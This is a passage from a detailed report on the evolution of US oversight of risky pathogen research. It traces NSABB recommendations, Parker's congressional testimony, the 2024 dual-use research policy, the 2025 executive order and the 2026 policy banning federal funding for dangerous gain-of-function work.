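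Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, thought the proposals would be a major overhaul if the government carried them out. But he told Mueller and Zimmer that he wanted an independent agency to run the system (*Expert panel votes for stricter rules on risky virus research*).

Nariyoshi Shinomiya, president of Japan's National Defense Medical College, and five colleagues in Japan and Britain questioned whether ePPP research was worth doing. Its defenders say it helps explain how viruses jump from animals to people, forecast outbreaks and choose vaccine strains. Shinomiya's group answered that computer models and gene analysis could explain the jumps, that rapid sequencing was more useful for forecasting, and that pathogens mutate too quickly for the research to help choose vaccine strains. They called for a moratorium, and for a possible ban on any such research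 whose significance nobody could demonstrate.

Kamil offered a counterexample, a 2015 study in which American researchers warned that SARS-like bat viruses could emerge in people. He suggested that the pandemic might never have happened if governments had acted on the warning. They did not, so the study is better evidence that the research can identify a threat than that it has prevented one.

### Parker's own position

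Parker gave his personal views to the House subcommittee on 18 October 2023, in a written *Statement for the Record* (Parker, 2023). He called the board's recommendations "common sense" and was confident that the government could carry them out without impeding innovation or pandemic preparedness. He argued that only a few scientists and institutions did the most dangerous work. OSTP should examine their concerns about the burden, he said, but protecting the public came first, because everyone was exposed to the risk and few people had been told about it or had consented to it.

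Parker thought a natural origin and a research accident were both plausible explanations for COVID-19, and he blamed the Chinese government for the loss of evidence that might have settled the matter. He also said the Wuhan Institute of Virology had done unnecessarily dangerous research, some of it with US money. But he wanted the gap in the rules closed whichever explanation was right, although many virologists suspected that reformers' arguments generally depended on the laboratory theory.

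On several points Parker went well beyond the board:

| Issue | The board's proposal | Parker's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the research | Institutions, funding agencies and the department, with a new federal office to advise | Congress should commission options for a biosafety authority independent of the funders |
| Accidents | No general duty to report them | Congress should make reporting mandatory for all research with hazardous pathogens |
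| Where ePPP research takes place | No limit on location | Congress and the administration should consider confining it to one federal laboratory |

He thought Britain and Canada had more effective systems than the United States, largely because they separated safety oversight from the bodies that fund and conduct research. He said American self-policing had been "somewhat effective", but that safety staff were open to pressure from institutions judged on their scientific output. He still wanted scientists and universities to identify risky projects, as he had at the board's meeting, and warned against creating bureaucracy for its own sake.

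He cited 219 reports made to the federal select agent program in 2019 of possible exposures or releases outside primary containment. Institutions referred 1,076 people for medical assessment, and none of the incidents caused illness or spread. He took this as a sign that laboratories can report promptly and that mishaps are common. Laboratories outside that program had few reporting requirements.

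The single laboratory would be the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which the government built to assess biological threats. Parker argued that using it would reduce the safety risks and spare universities the extra oversight and liability. He did not explain how the center would accommodate the universities' projects or what would happen to research it could not take on.

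### No count of the projects

Three days before the vote, David Gillum, the chief safety officer at Arizona State University, asked the board how much extra work and cost its proposals would create for each institution, and whether NIH could quantify the effect. The minutes record no answer. Kamil complained that the draft lacked an adequate cost-benefit analysis.

The critics had no figure either. Lowen and her co-authors predicted a "massive increase" in federal oversight, and Gronvall a "huge oversight burden". Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at the University of Saskatchewan, asked in the *Times* article whether the rules would affect a few more studies or nearly all of virology. Eyal's group wrote that only three of at least 11 studies that seemed to qualify had gone to the department, but this count of apparent failures under the old definition gives little indication of how many projects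 a wider one would add.

Parker's "few" and the virologists' "most" may be compatible, because he was talking about projects that might create an ePPP, while much of their concern was about the far larger number that somebody would have to check under the DURC rules. A rough estimate of that larger number should have been possible, since some universities already assessed all their pathogen research for the seven effects and could have counted the projects. Neither side cited such a count. When the government issued its new policy in 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* said only that the policy "potentially expands" the number of projects that qualify as DURC.

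## The 2024 policy and its replacement in 2026

In September 2023 OSTP asked the public how far it should follow the board's recommendations. Its *Request for Information* (2023) cited five of them by number and suggested narrower versions of three.

The board wanted DURC assessments for work with any pathogen if the work might produce one of the seven effects. OSTP suggested limiting them to one or more of three groups: select agents that affect people, whose possession the government regulates; pathogens in the upper two of NIH's four risk groups; and any pathogen, if the experiment would require a high-containment laboratory. OSTP also asked whether a PPP should have to spread by the respiratory route, and whether to keep a smaller exemption for vaccine research. It considered going further than the board only on computational work, by requiring review of models that would directly enable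 someone to design an enhanced pathogen.

### Two categories of research

OSTP issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* on 6 May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare for it. The policy replaced the two DURC policies and P3CO with a single framework with two categories.

Category 1 was the successor to DURC. A project belonged in it if it involved a listed agent or toxin, could reasonably be expected to lead to at least one of nine outcomes, and the university or funding agency judged that others could misapply the results to cause serious harm. The new list replaced the old list of 15 with all 68 select agents, including those that threaten only animals or crops, plus every pathogen in Risk Group 4, the most dangerous, and most of those in Risk Group 3. Seasonal influenza and most herpesviruses are in Risk Group 2, so much of the routine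 work that virologists had worried about stayed outside Category 1. The nine outcomes were the old seven effects divided more finely, except that recreating extinct agents moved to Category 2.

Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs), the new name for ePPPs. The policy defined a PPP as a pathogen that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and would probably cause moderate to severe disease or death. A PEPP was a PPP that resulted from experiments making a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better able to escape existing immunity, and that "may pose a significant threat" to public health, health systems or national security. As before, the starting pathogen did not have to be dangerous to people. But Epstein points out that the policy would not cover a PPP made from a microbe that caused no disease, because the starting microbe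 had to be a pathogen.

This definition settled the cases that the board's "and/or" had left open. An enhanced virus that spread easily and made people moderately ill would qualify, as the board wanted, but a deadly virus that barely spread would not, nor would a very contagious one that caused only mild illness. OSTP kept the part of the board's change that brought in viruses like the one that causes COVID-19 and left out the part that might have brought in pathogens with a single dangerous trait. But OSTP's threat condition was looser than the board's, which required a pathogen to be likely to pose a "severe" threat. Epstein thinks the looser wording makes the category larger, though neither version specifies a number.

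### Who reviewed what

The investigator had to make the first assessment and flag possible Category 1 or 2 work when she applied for funding. If the proposal passed scientific review and the agency was considering funding it, a committee of at least five people at her university decided whether the work was in scope, weighed its risks against its benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The board had wanted the university to check before she applied. Under OSTP's sequence, universities didn't have to assess proposals that no agency wanted to fund.

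The funding agency decided on Category 1 proposals itself but had to send Category 2 proposals to a department-level panel, whose members could not report directly to the head of the office that might fund the work. The panel made a recommendation, and an official of at least assistant secretary rank, or a senior designee, made the final decision. Agencies were to finish their reviews within 90 days where practicable.

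OSTP dropped one of the panel's tests, a change the board had not proposed. The 2017 guidance had required that the pathogen a project would create be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this requirement the most important of the eight. He argues that making a pathogen unlikely ever to arise outside the laboratory creates a new danger and gives scientists little to prepare for. Reviewers still had to find that the benefits justified the risks, which might exclude the same projects. But he worries that without the requirement, researchers could argue that basic knowledge might someday prove valuable enough to justify almost any risk.

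### The board's advice and the final text

| Subject | The board's advice | The 2024 policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single framework | Merge the DURC and P3CO rules | One policy with two categories | Adopted |
| PPP definition | Lower both tests to "moderately or highly" and join them with "and/or" | Wide spread and at least moderate disease | Narrowed |
| Agents for DURC review | Any pathogen, toxin or other agent | A much longer list | Narrowed |
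| Surveillance and vaccine exclusions | Remove them | No blanket exclusion | Adopted |
| Duties of institutions | Identify risky work early, with federal money and an office to advise | Detailed duties and penalties, but no money or central office | Duties adopted, support dropped |
| Private funding | Equivalent oversight whoever pays | Institutions with federal money attest to their own oversight; others act voluntarily | Narrowed |
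| Transparency | Publish the main reasons for each ePPP funding decision | A yearly public report on the types of Category 2 work funded | Narrowed |
| In silico research | No DURC review for now, but keep watching | Voluntary review by institutions | Adopted |
| Safer alternatives | No safer way to obtain the same benefits | No equally effective, safer way to answer the same question | Dropped |

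The safer-alternatives test barely changed from 2017. Epstein considers the board's proposed rewording non-substantive, but the new wording would have made the test harder to pass by framing the research question narrowly.

OSTP's handling of the exclusions answered some of the virologists' objections. The policy described surveillance, vaccine research and antiviral development as typically outside Category 2, because such work does not usually enhance a pathogen. A project that did produce a PEPP would need review whatever its purpose. Denison had complained in 2022 that the old exemptions left out antiviral drugs, and the new policy at least treated all three kinds of work alike.

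The board had proposed a fast review for emergencies. OSTP instead let a department head suspend the oversight process for all research on a particular agent for renewable periods of 180 days, if the work was urgent and its benefits exceeded its risks. This gave researchers more leeway than the board's plan. Epstein would have preferred a single suspension, since 180 days should be long enough to review any urgent project.

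The 2024 policy arguably weakened oversight of privately funded research. The 2014 DURC policy had sent privately funded projects at federally supported institutions to a federal agency for oversight. The new policy left their review to the institutions, which had to attest that they were doing it and report the number of studies each year. Companies with no federal life sciences funding still had no obligations. A 2023 study by Gryphon Scientific, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector, though nobody knows how much of that would fall into either of the policy's categories.

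The board's influence on the 2024 policy is harder to establish than the overlap between the policy and the board's recommendations. The policy does not mention the NSABB. It cites the 2022 biodefense strategy and a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a month before the board voted. That law required OSTP to set a policy for reviewing enhanced pathogens, with measures for transparency and for unexpected results, so those features might well have appeared without the board.

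OSTP credited the board most clearly in its 2023 request, where it used the board's recommendations as the starting point for its questions on the single framework, the PPP definition, the DURC agents, the exclusions and in silico work. The duties of institutions also resemble the board's proposals, but they resemble the 2014 DURC policy as well. OSTP attributed the need to define "reasonably anticipated" to GAO, and the final policy used almost the same definition OSTP had suggested in its request.

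### Parker before the Senate

Parker told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 11 July 2024 that the policy was a step in the right direction and adopted some of the board's "common-sense recommendations", according to *Risky Research* (2025), the committee's published record of the hearing. He was speaking for himself and not for the board. He particularly liked the policy's wider scope, the accompanying 85 pages of guidance and examples, and the possibility that institutions could lose federal funding for breaking the rules.

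In his written testimony, Parker was less confident that the policy would work. Universities had many new duties but no money to carry them out, and he warned, "Unfunded mandates often fail." He thought Congress could solve this by moving existing money. Regulating all the select agents cost $26.5 million in 2016, when the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had $4.7 billion for research.

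He also doubted that the policy would fix the main failure of P3CO, which was that HHS had received so few projects for review. If an investigator did not flag her work, it was unclear whether anyone else would notice. Agencies could ask questions and make site visits, but they might not know which projects to ask about. Parker proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which scientists would keep the first responsibility and an authority independent of the funding agencies would check them. He also wanted a confidential, no-fault system for reporting accidents and near misses, similar to the one in aviation. The policy had no such system, even for work with PEPPs.

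Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used Parker's position to argue for independent oversight. He said he respected what Parker had achieved as chair of the NSABB, but that the chair reported to a department whose research he was supposed to oversee, and that the department could ignore or dismiss him. The board advised on policy and did not oversee research, but that supports Esvelt's point, since nobody outside the funding departments oversaw the research.

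Senator Rand Paul had introduced a bill the day before to create a board of that kind, with the power to block federal funding. He stressed that the bill would not ban gain-of-function research. Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, wanted a moratorium until after a wider public debate. Parker thought research that could create pandemic-capable pathogens should be "limited and regulated". He doubted that it would do much for vaccines, because a natural pandemic was unlikely to follow the evolutionary path scientists had simulated. But he did not propose stopping research with a compelling justification.

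### The executive order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) and called for a new policy. It also directed officials to look for ways to control such work done without federal funding. NIH issued instructions on 7 May and 18 June for identifying the affected projects and suspending or terminating them.

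Parker was then the National Security Council's senior director for biosecurity at the White House. Early reports had wrongly described him as head of the pandemic preparedness office, a separate body. He resigned in July 2025, a year before the new policy came out. His job makes it plausible that he worked on the order, but it does not show that he drafted it or agreed with all of it, and the 2026 policy does not mention him. The order was stricter than the approach he had recommended to the Senate ten months earlier.

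### A ban in place of a review

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the 2024 policy. It prohibits federal funding for DGOF research, which it defines by two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. These are nearly identical to the seven DURC effects and range from making an agent more harmful to recreating an extinct one. Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". These can affect public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and include harm from dangerous information.

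The seven outcomes apply to any biological agent. In 2026 the government dropped the list of agents, as the board had proposed, and so came closer to the board's position in this respect than it had in 2024. It described the change as a move to a "risk-based approach". One of the outcomes, making an agent more harmful, explicitly includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Epstein had warned that the 2024 policy might miss pathogens that were not modified from existing ones. However, the government does not credit the NSABB in the new policy, and the list of effects is much older than the board's 2023 report.

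The seven outcomes have very different consequences under the board's recommendations and the 2026 policy. The board treated them as a reason to assess a project. Most projects would then have gone ahead, some with precautions, and even ePPP research could have received funding if its benefits justified the risks. The 2026 policy rules out DGOF research "in any circumstance". Under a footnote, however, reviewers are to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, and the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

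The ban also makes the loose wording of the seven outcomes more important. Adapting a human virus to mice, the example Brooke gave the board in 2023, changes the virus's host range. Under the board's plan, a researcher doing this would have had some extra paperwork. Now she has to show that her project could not have significant consequences for society. That should be easy for most work of this kind, but she could lose the grant over a mistake.

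### Research that might be dangerous

A second class of research, "potential" DGOF, can still receive federal money. It covers projects that could produce one of the seven outcomes and have significant consequences. The policy explains "potential" much as the 2024 policy explained "reasonably anticipated": experts would see a non-trivial likelihood. The ban applies once the risk becomes "substantial", but the policy does not specify that threshold. The virologist whose work might enable an animal virus to spread among people could therefore face either a review or a ban, depending on how her project's risk is judged.

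If a researcher faces a review, she and her university must prepare a full assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan has to include changes to the experiment that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. It then goes to a single review body for the whole government, which should make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The funding agency makes the final decision.

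The policy calls this body an "independent third-party review body", but the funding agencies set it up, and its members, who must have no conflicts of interest, will include government officials. It is more independent than a panel inside each department, but less so than the authority Parker had wanted. Each year it may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which investigators attested that their work was not DGOF or potential DGOF, which addresses his worry about unflagged projects.

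Penalties are also heavier. An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the DGOF definition, the investigator must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognize such a result can also bring penalties. Parker had favored blame-free reporting of accidents, and the virologists who criticized the board had wanted the same for surprising results. The new rule gives scientists a strong reason to report, but it may also discourage them from looking closely at ambiguous results.

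### Private, foreign and computational work

The ban covers only federal money. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must still evaluate all its research and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main funding agency every year, which is more than the 2024 policy required. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and may become ineligible for future funding if they do not. The government acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation, as members of the board had said of private research in 2023.

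The board had asked for research abroad to get the same review as research in the US. The guidance to the 2024 policy barred funding for Category 1 and 2 research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", regardless of risk, and requires US oversight standards for research in other foreign countries.

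Purely computational research remains exempt unless it involves such a country or a foreign institution or person of concern. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent, but a proposal to make that agent falls under the policy if the work would be DGOF or potential DGOF. This approach is close to the board's position and has the same weakness against misuse. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in biology and artificial intelligence.

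### Putting the policy into effect

The new rules did not immediately restart the research suspended in 2025. On 28 July 2026, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already identified as potential DGOF would stay on hold. They can enter the new process only after agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists.

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the review body. The deadline for guidance is less clear, because one passage gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, and another gives departments and agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH used the 120-day figure in its notice. Universities must also have their own review committees in place by 16 January. The suspension has no fixed end date, so a delay in either the guidance or the review body prolongs it.
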